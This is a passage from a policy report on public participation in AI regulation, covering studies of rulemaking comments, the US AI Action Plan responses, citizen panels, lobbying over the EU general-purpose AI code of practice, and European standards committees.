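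These encouraging rates cover only the provisions that agencies modified. Where both a proposal and a final rule were available, agencies modified only 8% of proposed provisions, kept about 49% as they were and dropped 43%. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 854 federal rules, in which Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

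A rule change that follows a public comment may have another cause. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) examined 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency and tracked individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. Agency staff revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, against 51.5% of the rest. But a controversial rule may attract many comments and also be heavily revised for political or technical reasons. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the difference shrank and was no longer statistically clear. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed.

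Opposing comments did not clearly lead to more revision than supportive ones, which suggests that officials weren't simply counting comments for and against. These results come from environmental rules, while Spangher and colleagues studied federal rulemaking in general. Rules on frontier AI might attract fewer commenters with relevant knowledge, which could make each knowledgeable commenter more influential.

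Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society organisations contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. This is evidence against the fear that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material.

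Tran and colleagues point out that companies also reach policymakers through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, so citation counts do not show that companies have less influence. The counts are also a poor measure of what a frontier developer can offer, because its most useful evidence may be unpublished test results that nobody can cite.

### The AI Action Plan: 10,068 replies

In April 2025, NITRD, the US office that coordinates federal computing research, published 10,068 responses to the Action Plan request. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and technology policy think tank, used AI to extract recommendations from them for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). It found that individuals had sent 9,313 of the responses and that about 95% of these concerned copyright, many focusing on artists.

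IFP took most of its policy ideas from 721 submissions by organisations, which yielded 4,784 recommendations. Of these, 1,129 concerned infrastructure and 605 concerned evidence of AI risks. On risks, respondents asked for standard tests, outside audits, incident reporting and a well-funded government centre to test models. Frontier developers tended to write about infrastructure, deregulation and international engagement and to avoid evidence of risks, although they know frontier models best and governments depend on them most for that evidence.

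IFP judged more than 90% of individual submissions, which implies more than 8,000, extremely short and lacking in substance. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a looser standard in *The People Have Spoken*. Their language model discarded only 485 of the 10,068 comments as having no meaningful policy input. An illustrator's two angry sentences about copyright may not contain a proposal an official can put in a plan, but the official can learn from them what the illustrator wants. Whether such a comment counts as substantive depends on whether the official is looking for proposals or for grievances.

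Carvão and colleagues also read 45 submissions closely. Most technology companies wanted light regulation, though established suppliers to businesses emphasized responsible use more than frontier developers and internet platforms did. Anthropic was one of the few companies to argue for safety measures. Universities and advocacy groups put more weight on safety, civil liberties and trust. The study's automated results for "civil society" do not isolate the views of rights groups and unions, because that category also included trade associations and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase.

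The White House released its non-binding AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. *AI in every home*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with 755 comments from organisations. The plan matched common requests for AI education, data centres, energy supply and cooperation between government and business. It also gave a large role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which many respondents had praised.

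The plan omitted three common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. Copyright was the main concern of individual respondents, the largest group, and nearly all of them had raised it. On safety, the plan supported evaluations and research into how AI systems work, as some respondents had wanted, but not a general system of risk-based rules. The White House also added priorities that few organisations had raised, such as action against "woke AI", and told agencies to consider a state's AI regulation when awarding some federal money.

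The overlap with companies' requests is weak evidence that their comments persuaded anyone. The administration had announced its preference for fewer burdens before it asked for comments, and many companies already agreed. It did not publish a draft plan with its request, as it would have with a proposed rule, so outsiders cannot compare versions from before and after the comments.

### Sorting submissions with language models

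An official would need about 42 working weeks to read 10,068 submissions at ten minutes each. At least seven US federal agencies now report using AI tools to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues.

Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, built such a tool and ran it on 4,322 submissions to the European Commission about the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law. The subject isn't AI safety, but the method would work on any written consultation. Software first turns PDF attachments into text, removes headers and damaged pages, and splits the rest into paragraphs. Each paragraph then gets a score:

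score = 0.55 × length + 0.45 × share of letters − 0.35 × digit penalty

Each component ranges from 0 to 1, and the system normally sends paragraphs that score at least 0.50 to the language model. An ordinary paragraph with values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.81 and is sent. A short line of figures with values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.25, so it may never reach the model, even if it contains a proposed safety threshold. Bertaglia and colleagues acknowledge that the filter handles tables and itemised recommendations poorly. Replies typed into the web form, which made up 94% of submissions, skip the filter.

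The model then lists the topics in each passage and must support each one with an exact quotation. It can use seven topics that the designers chose in advance or create new ones. It created 1,458 new labels, many of them near-duplicates, and software and a manual check reduced these to 224. The remaining labels included age verification and digital ownership, which the original categories would have missed. An official can click from any topic back to the passage and the full submission.

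The system produced 15,368 topic entries and 20,951 quotations. To test it, Bertaglia and colleagues searched for each quotation in its source and found a match for 99.1%, allowing for small differences, which leaves almost 200 unmatched. More importantly, the test measures whether the quotation exists, not whether the topic is right or whether the model missed something. If someone writes that age checks would do nothing about addictive design, the system could file the sentence under age verification alone and still pass. They leave a systematic test of topic quality to future work.

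Other projects have tested more of the process. Human checkers reviewed 50 labels from each of eleven steps in Spangher and colleagues' system and upheld 95% of them. Carvão and colleagues compared two language models, which agreed on about 99% of respondents' institution types but only about 85% of respondents' views on AI. Agreement between models is a weaker test than human checking because both models can make the same mistake. Still, the gap suggests that officials can trust software more to identify a respondent's type of institution than the respondent's views.

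A language model would be a poor substitute for the public. When Spangher and colleagues asked language models to comment on proposed rules, only 18–30% of the feedback aligned with real people's comments. Most models agreed most with government commenters and least with labour unions, and giving them personas to imitate did not solve the problem. An agency that used a model to predict objections could therefore miss workers' objections.

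### Comments produced in bulk

Language models also make submissions easier to write. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) distinguishes three practices that often occur together. An advocacy group may ask thousands of real supporters to send the same letter, software may write the text, or somebody may sign a comment with the name of a person who didn't send it. Only the last is deceptive by definition, and ACUS stresses that mass participation is not a problem in itself.

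A dispute over gas appliances in southern California shows how these can combine. In June 2025 the region's air pollution authority rejected a proposal to phase out the appliances by seven votes to five. CiviClick, a platform that advertises itself as AI-powered, had generated more than 20,000 comments against the proposal, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report republished by Government Technology. Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, recounts in *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) that when staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written. The blog says the emails had some influence on the authority. They may have mattered in such a close vote, but nobody can show that they decided the result.

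ACUS recommends using software to group identical comments, checking that a human is submitting, and letting people disown comments sent in their names. Each measure has gaps. Grouping software works best on repeated wording, but a language model can express one argument in thousands of different ways. Checking that a human submitted a comment does not show who wrote it.

Officials can also reduce the incentive to submit comments in bulk. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to group comments by issue and disclose how much weight they give to different kinds. Form letters would count as a sign of public interest but not as independent technical evidence. This fits the duty to respond, under which agencies can give one good answer to an objection submitted in 20,000 versions. It offers less protection when elected or appointed board members treat the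 number of messages they receive as a measure of public opinion.

### Citizen panels

A citizen panel avoids a flood of responses because the organiser decides who takes part. Suppose a government writes to 10,000 randomly chosen households and 400 people volunteer. A computer then draws 60 of them so that the group matches the population by age, sex, region and education. This corrects for a surplus of, say, retired graduates, but not fully for the absence of people who wouldn't give up several weekends. Paying participants and providing childcare helps bring in more of those people.

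The members then hear from and question specialists, discuss the issues in facilitated small groups, and draft and vote on recommendations. Whoever chooses the specialists has much the same influence as the author of a consultation's questions. A panel on frontier AI that hears only from developers may never learn that outsiders dispute the developers' tests. Finally, the authority should reply to each recommendation and give reasons for any it rejects. Unless a law or an earlier promise requires a reply, members depend on the authority's goodwill to get one, much as respondents to a request for information do.

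Belgium held a panel on AI while it chaired the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024. Sixty randomly selected residents met over three weekends between February and April and agreed on nine key messages about AI in the EU. The panel came too late to shape the main contents of the AI Act, which EU negotiators had settled in December 2023. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, while the panel was still meeting. The panel's advice could still inform how the EU applied the Act and what it did next, but Belgium's term in the chair ended in June, and Belgium could not bind the other member states.

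The People's Panel on AI in the United Kingdom was smaller, and the government had not commissioned it, so ministers had no obligation to respond. In the week of the 2023 Bletchley summit, Connected by Data, a non-profit group that campaigns for a public say over data, brought together 11 people chosen by lot. They followed the AI Fringe, a series of public events held around the summit, discussed what they had heard, and made recommendations, including a continuing role for citizens in governing AI nationally and internationally.

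Neither group was large enough to measure public opinion. Even a random sample of 60 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, more than four times that of the AP-NORC poll. Panels are useful because they show what people recommend after hearing the evidence and each other's objections, which a poll cannot capture. But they are slow and expensive for the number of people they reach. Sahoo and Chhawacharia, who support such panels, concede that some organisations may not be able to afford deliberation.

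An open consultation on a draft rule for model testing is much more likely than a panel of sixty people chosen by lot to find an engineer who knows why the test fails. The panel members are better placed to say how much delay they would accept in return for a lower risk of disaster, a question on which the engineer has no special authority. A government could use the consultation to collect technical objections and then ask a panel to decide the remaining trade-offs between risk and benefit, provided the text was still open to change.

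## Drafting rules together: the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union appointed thirteen independent experts to write its code of practice on general-purpose AI, whereas officials write the text in an ordinary consultation. It invited the companies that the code was meant for, along with hundreds of other organisations, to comment on three drafts before the final version of July 2025.

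The EU needed a code because the duties in its AI Act are broad. According to the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which opened the drafting process, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model carries systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, test the model, secure it and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

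The code fills in details that the Act leaves open, such as how thorough a test has to be and exactly which risks a provider has to look for. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to prove in some other way that it complies with the Act. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the code as key to implementing the Act and the discussions about it as heated.

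### Article 56 and the drafting rules

Under *Article 56* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office "may invite" all providers of general-purpose models to participate in drawing up a code. Civil society organisations, academics, other companies and independent experts "may support the process". Consulting civil society is also optional in the Act's preamble. Under *Recital 116*, the AI Office "could, where appropriate, consult with" such organisations.

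Neither group therefore had a legal right to participate. But the wording lets providers help draft the text and gives everyone else a supporting role, and the AI Office based its procedure on that difference. Article 56 also requires the AI Office to aim for a code that takes due account of everyone with an interest in it, including people affected by AI, but does not specify who may speak to the drafters.

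The AI Office accepted applications from 30 July to 25 August 2024, less than four weeks in the middle of the European summer. Organisations had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, and model providers had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to. A consultation at the same time drew about 430 submissions, which the drafters used for their first version. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements* reports that at this meeting the Commission revealed differences between providers and other participants.

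Participants could join any of four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, another with identifying and assessing systemic risks, a third with reducing those risks, and the last with providers' internal governance. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from academics and other independent experts who had volunteered. The chairs and vice-chairs read the comments, decided what to do with them and wrote the next draft.

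In the second round, for example, the AI Office published the second draft on 19 December 2024 and opened a survey for written comments the same day, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025). The working groups met in the week of 13 January. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs the following week, and a summary meeting for everyone took place on 27 January. The chairs then produced the third draft, which the AI Office published on 11 March. It had two commitments for all providers and sixteen for providers of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Participants had until 30 March to comment.

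Participants never voted. They could speak, but the thirteen experts wrote the text, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, decided whether it was adequate. The term "joint drafting" therefore overstates the role of most of the thousand participants.

The Act required a code by 2 May 2025. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, about ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties took effect.

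### Workshops for some, up-votes for others

Model providers could attend the same meetings as everyone else, but they also had their own workshops. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that these let providers "discuss directly with the Chairs and Vice-Chairs" in all four drafting rounds. The chairs led the discussion with questions, some of which could come from the providers' consultation submissions. Everyone spoke under Chatham House rules, so participants could use what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to send high-level minutes to all participants.

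*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl, reports that the other participants had to submit questions in advance through Slido, an online tool that lets participants vote for each other's questions. The AI Office would normally consider the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat, and could react to speakers only with emojis. If 300 people attend such a meeting and the chairs take ten questions, at most one person in thirty gets an answer.

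Voting on questions, though a reasonable way to run a crowded online meeting, favours groups that can coordinate, and the AI Office made coordination difficult. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not receive one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked people up afterwards to find possible allies. The deadline to apply for a speaking slot on a document sometimes fell before participants had seen it, which was hard for organisations with one or two people following the whole process.

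Civil society organisations had long asked for their own workshop. In March 2025 the Commission announced that the chairs planned to invite them to additional workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that they got only one, after the third draft, where they learned that only minor changes were still possible. Insiders also said that the other participants had never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops.

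Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, and much of its evidence comes from people it does not name. Its claims about missing minutes and sidestepped questions come from these anonymous sources, but the AI Office itself announced the separate workshops before the drafting began.

### The discrimination clause

The most revealing dispute was over which risks providers have to look for. The second draft required them to assess and reduce one class of risks, such as nuclear risks and a loss of human oversight, and listed a second class only "for consideration". The first class included large-scale illegal discrimination, so a provider would have had to examine, for instance, whether a model that thousands of employers use to sort job applications tends to reject women.

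Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to make checks for large-scale discrimination optional. Their requests were in confidential papers that they sent to member states and that Corporate Europe Observatory later saw. The third draft made these checks optional unless the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

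The order of events suggests that the lobbying worked, but the chairs had given their own reasons. Sixteen organisations and individuals who had taken part in the process replied to three of those reasons in *Civil society's urgent warning* (5Rights Foundation, 2025), a letter to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen.

One reason was convenience, since the chairs wanted to build on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories answered that only one of those frameworks contained a serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. If so, a code modelled on them would turn the companies' omissions into the official standard. This is a good reply, because although existing practice can show that a measure is feasible, it cannot show that a risk is unimportant.

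The chairs also argued that discrimination arises more clearly in a finished product than in the underlying model. This argument has some merit, because the company that builds a hiring tool chooses what information the model receives and how its scores are used. The signatories pointed out that bias can also come from how a provider trains and fine-tunes the model, which the maker of the hiring tool often can't inspect. They added that the Act requires model providers to assess systemic risks even when other companies have their own duties.

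The remaining argument, a legal one, is the hardest to settle. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Much weaker software can also discriminate, so on a strict reading discrimination isn't specific to those capabilities. But the same definition lists negative effects on fundamental rights among the things that make a risk systemic, and a reading that excluded nearly all such effects would leave those words with little effect. In its 2024 call, the AI Office had summarized the parts of the definition as alternatives, joined by "or". That summary is not law, but it helps explain why participants felt the rules had changed halfway through.

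Some of the Act's negotiators sided with civil society. In March 2025, a group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the Parliament, wrote to Virkkunen. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary", which they said had never been the intention. They called the move undemocratic and asked her to reject the code if necessary. Their account of the Act's intent carries some weight, but courts interpret the text that the legislators adopted, and politicians who lost a point in the negotiations have a reason to remember it differently.

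The final code was a compromise. Its Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Large-scale illegal discrimination did not return to the mandatory list. But signatories must also search for other systemic risks, and in that search they have to consider risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. If a provider concludes that its model could cause discrimination on a systemic scale, it must assess and reduce that risk too. The critics therefore regained a duty to look for such risks but not a guaranteed assessment, because the provider makes the first judgement about whether what it has found is systemic.

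### Was the extra access justified?

The Commission rejected the charge of favouritism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted in Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second claim appears to conflict with the AI Office's rules, which gave providers workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation".

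A better defence is that the unequal access was deliberate and reasonable. The code is addressed mainly to providers, who would have to follow it and who know what is technically feasible. There were also few of them. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the providers invited to the workshops, which implies a little over thirty in all. That is about 3% of the thousand participants, or 8% of the nearly 400 organisations that the AI Office approved. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Office gave providers direct access but also included civil society, which the Act did not require.

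The number of participants is a poor measure of influence when nobody votes. Thirty companies that can explain a problem to the drafters, hear the reply and answer it are better placed to influence the code than 900 people competing for ten questions. The other participants' lack of a legal right to be invited does little to settle whether they were included well, since the providers had no such right either, and a public body that chooses to include people can still do it badly.

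The case for separate workshops also depends on what the chairs discussed in them. A provider probably knows best whether it can finish a certain test within a month, and it may answer more frankly in private. But whether discrimination belongs on the mandatory list is mostly a question about law and which harms matter. Providers have no special authority on that question, and they have an obvious interest in a short list. The chairs could have limited the workshops to technical matters, or held one for civil society in each round. Even sending out the minutes would have let other participants rebut what the companies said.

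The imbalance may have grown towards the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in June that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access in the final stage of drafting. By then, the wider group could no longer submit written comments. The US government was also pressing the Commission, which rules on workshop attendance could not have prevented. Its mission to the EU had sent a letter opposing the code, and Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Bloomberg, reports that it also wanted the EU to pause the Act.

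### The complaint about the consultancies

The AI Office hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to help run the process. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that all three had ties to companies that the code would cover. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and named it a partner of the year at the end of 2024, while Wavestone was working on the code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. CEPS's corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

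How much this matters depends on what the contractors did. Insiders said the contractors mostly organised meetings, handled communications and collected questions, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Anyone summarising several hundred submissions can unintentionally weaken an objection by shortening it, though nobody has shown that this happened. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied EU conflict-of-interest policy, told the two groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, but could be a problem from a democratic point of view even if they were legal.

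In May 2025 the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The complaint appears to have led to little. *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, in The Brussels Times, lists three AI inquiries that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, described as ongoing in 2026, and none of them concerns the consultancies. She may have closed the case by then or never opened an inquiry.

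### All or nothing for the Commission

One of the three inquiries concerns the code, though it began with a different complaint. The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, including during development. A member of the European Parliament noticed that the code seems to exempt providers from this in some circumstances and asked the Commission to make the code consistent with the Act. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. Anjinho opened her inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, and asked the Commission why it could not assess individual parts.

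The answer matters beyond energy data. If the Commission can only accept or reject the whole text, a weak clause will survive if the rest is good enough, and rejection becomes harder as the deadline approaches. The thirteen experts, and whoever had persuaded them, would then have had more power over the details than a merely advisory body has. Co-regulation is supposed to give the public authority the final say, but a single decision on 100 clauses gives it limited control over each one.

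The Commission can go further by approving a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that gives the code "general validity" throughout the EU. The member of parliament wanted it to do so, and Anjinho asked how it would decide. Under Article 56, the Commission could also write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, which served as a warning to providers that they could not escape detailed rules by wrecking the code.

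### The power to refuse

A civil society group that disliked the code could complain or leave. Reporters Without Borders left, while others stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them, although one representative worried that their presence would let the drafters "rubber stamp" the result. A large provider could do more damage by staying out, because a code that the leading developers ignored would be close to worthless. Another civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation.

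A simple example shows where this power comes from. Suppose that following the code would cost a provider €12 million a year, while proving compliance in another way would cost €10 million. Leaving reputation aside, the provider will sign only if the code costs no more than the alternative, so here it does not sign. To change that, the drafters can soften the code until following it costs €10 million or less. Otherwise, the AI Office has to raise the cost of the alternative to at least €12 million, for example by demanding more evidence from companies that have not signed.

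The chairs controlled only the text of the code. While they were writing it, the AI Office's enforcement powers were still more than a year away, so nobody knew how demanding the office would be with companies that did not sign. Softening the text was the only concession the chairs could offer immediately. The signatories of the 5Rights letter feared they would do so, writing that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

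The copyright section fits the pattern. Earlier drafts would have made providers carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others. The third draft asked them only to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". A prohibition on uses of a model that infringe copyright became a commitment to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. Wording like this is cheaper for companies to comply with and makes a breach harder for outsiders to prove.

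A provider could also ignore the Act and risk a fine. If it expects a 20% chance of a €30 million fine, its expected cost is €6 million, less than either form of compliance. If the chance rises to 50%, the expected cost is €15 million, and the provider complies by the €10 million route, still without signing. To get providers to sign, the regulator therefore has to both punish companies that do nothing and be strict about what it accepts in place of the code.

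Softening a code to attract more signatories also reduces what it requires of companies that would have signed anyway. Suppose a code would cost each of ten providers €12 million. If two refuse to sign and do nothing, the other eight spend €96 million on compliance. Softening the code so that it costs each provider €10 million brings in all ten, who spend €100 million. But if only one would have refused, softening cuts the total from €108 million to €100 million. And if the two refusers would have spent €10 million each on proving compliance in another way, total spending under the original code would have been €116 million. Spending is a crude stand-in for safety, but the example suggests that a longer list of signatories is worth a weaker text only when several companies would otherwise do very little, and EU law requires them to do something even if they don't sign.

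The Commission encouraged providers to sign mainly by promising them convenience, with a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than other providers would have, as Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Virkkunen went further when she presented the final text. The AI, Data & Analytics Network quoted her as saying, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs." She was inviting providers to sign, so she naturally stressed their needs, but a rights group that had spent months arguing for stricter wording might have read the sentence as an admission that the code favoured providers.

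### Who signed, and what happened next

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller European companies such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. A newsletter, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), counted 29 signatories in February 2026. The list may have shrunk since, or the two counts may include different companies.

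Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Apple, which was invited to the provider workshops, is not on the list of signatories, nor are the best-known Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Google signed despite its earlier doubts. Meta's refusal, even after the text had been softened, is some evidence against the view that the companies simply dictated it. The calculation would also predict this split, since a company whose practices already resemble the code gives up little by signing.

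Providers that refuse to sign the code now face more pressure. The AI Office's powers to enforce the duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. He describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. If the AI Office measures non-signatories against the same chapters, as his account suggests, they will gain little by refusing to sign. The code would then also influence companies that never agreed to it, so it would matter more who shaped it.

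By the start of February 2026, the AI Office and the code's signatories had set up the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help companies apply the code consistently. Civil society organisations are not members. A regulator has good reasons to meet the companies that have to apply the code, and membership gives companies another reason to sign. But much of the code's force depends on phrases like "reasonable efforts", and discussing how to apply them can change what the code requires without changing its text.

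The taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, two weeks before enforcement began. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office explained how providers could improve their risk assessments by studying how a model is used after release. It also discussed providers' duty to help rights holders learn about the web crawlers that collect training data.

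The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses. Some companies use these to reserve the right to proceed if a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe system, reasoning that one more such system adds little to the danger. These clauses recreate the two-developer race, because if every company has one, the least careful company can release all the others from their limits. The AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. People outside the industry, especially those who would bear the added risk, would have a lot to say about what counts as exceptional.

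Some of the interpretation is public. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, covers a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The code requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The report interprets this requirement using the ordinary meaning of its words, related law and the purpose of the rule. It also compares the requirement with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist. Trade unions and rights groups can read and dispute this checklist, unlike conversations in the taskforce.

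## Technical standards committees

The code of practice covers general-purpose models. For AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or screens benefit claims, the EU relies on harmonised standards. European standards organisations write these technical standards at the European Commission's request, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the law.

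Since 1985, the EU has made product rules by setting "essential requirements" in law, for example that a toy must not catch fire easily, and leaving engineers to work out the test. The AI Act likewise requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, but it doesn't specify how accurate a system has to be.

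### From a legal duty to a presumption of compliance

On 22 May 2023, before the Act had passed, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas. Both are private bodies whose members are national standards organisations, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, the Commission left out a third European body, ETSI, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

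Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards in five working groups. National bodies appoint the experts in these groups, but at this level the experts speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. When a draft is ready, the national bodies invite public comments on it and later vote on the final text. Each national body takes its position from a "mirror committee" of its own members, which companies can join for a fee.

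European Commission officials then check the standard against the Act. If they are satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of compliance begins. The table shows who can speak and who decides at each step, mostly as the Commission described the process to the European Ombudsman in February 2026.

| Step | Who may speak | Who decides |
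|---|---|---|
| Request | Groups that the Commission consults, including the Act's Advisory Forum | The Commission; CEN and CENELEC then accept or refuse |
| Drafting | Experts from national bodies, four EU-funded interest groups, Commission observers | The experts, by consensus |
| Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national body | National bodies and JTC 21, which deal with the comments |
| Formal vote | National bodies | National bodies |
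| Review and publication | Commission officials | The Commission |
| Later objection | Member states and the European Parliament | The Commission, which can keep, restrict or withdraw the reference |

The four interest groups represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. EU law guarantees them a place in the discussion, but neither they nor the Commission can vote. Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21. They don't draft, but they can warn the experts that a clause would fail the final review. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission therefore had a chance to correct individual clauses early, which it says it could not do when it assessed the finished code of practice.

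As with the code of practice, companies may prove compliance without following the standard. But the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that following it can be the only way to do so in practice. Most providers of high-risk systems also certify their own products, so they judge themselves against the standard without an outside inspector.

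### Value judgements in a technical forum

Before the AI Act, harmonised standards dealt mainly with health and safety. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, academics cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, observed that the Act is the first law to use such standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. The Act requires providers to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, which someone has to define.

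Suppose a welfare agency uses AI to screen 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. On a strict setting, the system catches 90 of the frauds but also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest claimants, or 495 people. On a lenient setting, it catches 60 frauds and flags 1% of honest claimants, or 99 people. The strict setting catches 30 more frauds but wrongly flags 396 more people, so it is better only if missing one fraud is worse than wrongly investigating about 13 people. Engineers can measure the error rates, but they can't settle that question by measurement. A standard that capped false alarms at 2% of honest claimants would settle it by ruling out the strict setting for every company that followed the standard, including companies whose engineers never thought of it as a moral choice.

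The choice of what to measure also matters. A system with an overall error rate of 2% might make errors in 1% of cases for nine-tenths of the population and in 11% for the remaining tenth. The system would pass a standard based only on the overall rate, but reporting a separate rate for each group would reveal the disparity.

Committees can avoid these decisions by prescribing a procedure instead of a result, which leaves the value judgement to the company. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to do this and that it makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, pointed out that a company could complete every required step to detect bias and still sell a harmful system.

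### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members, and their code of conduct asks participants not to reveal who else attended or who they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore made its own count, published in January 2025. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people named in others' posts, and checked other online sources such as conference profiles.

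Companies employed 54 of the 143 people identified and consultancies employed 24, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The remaining 29 were from other groups.

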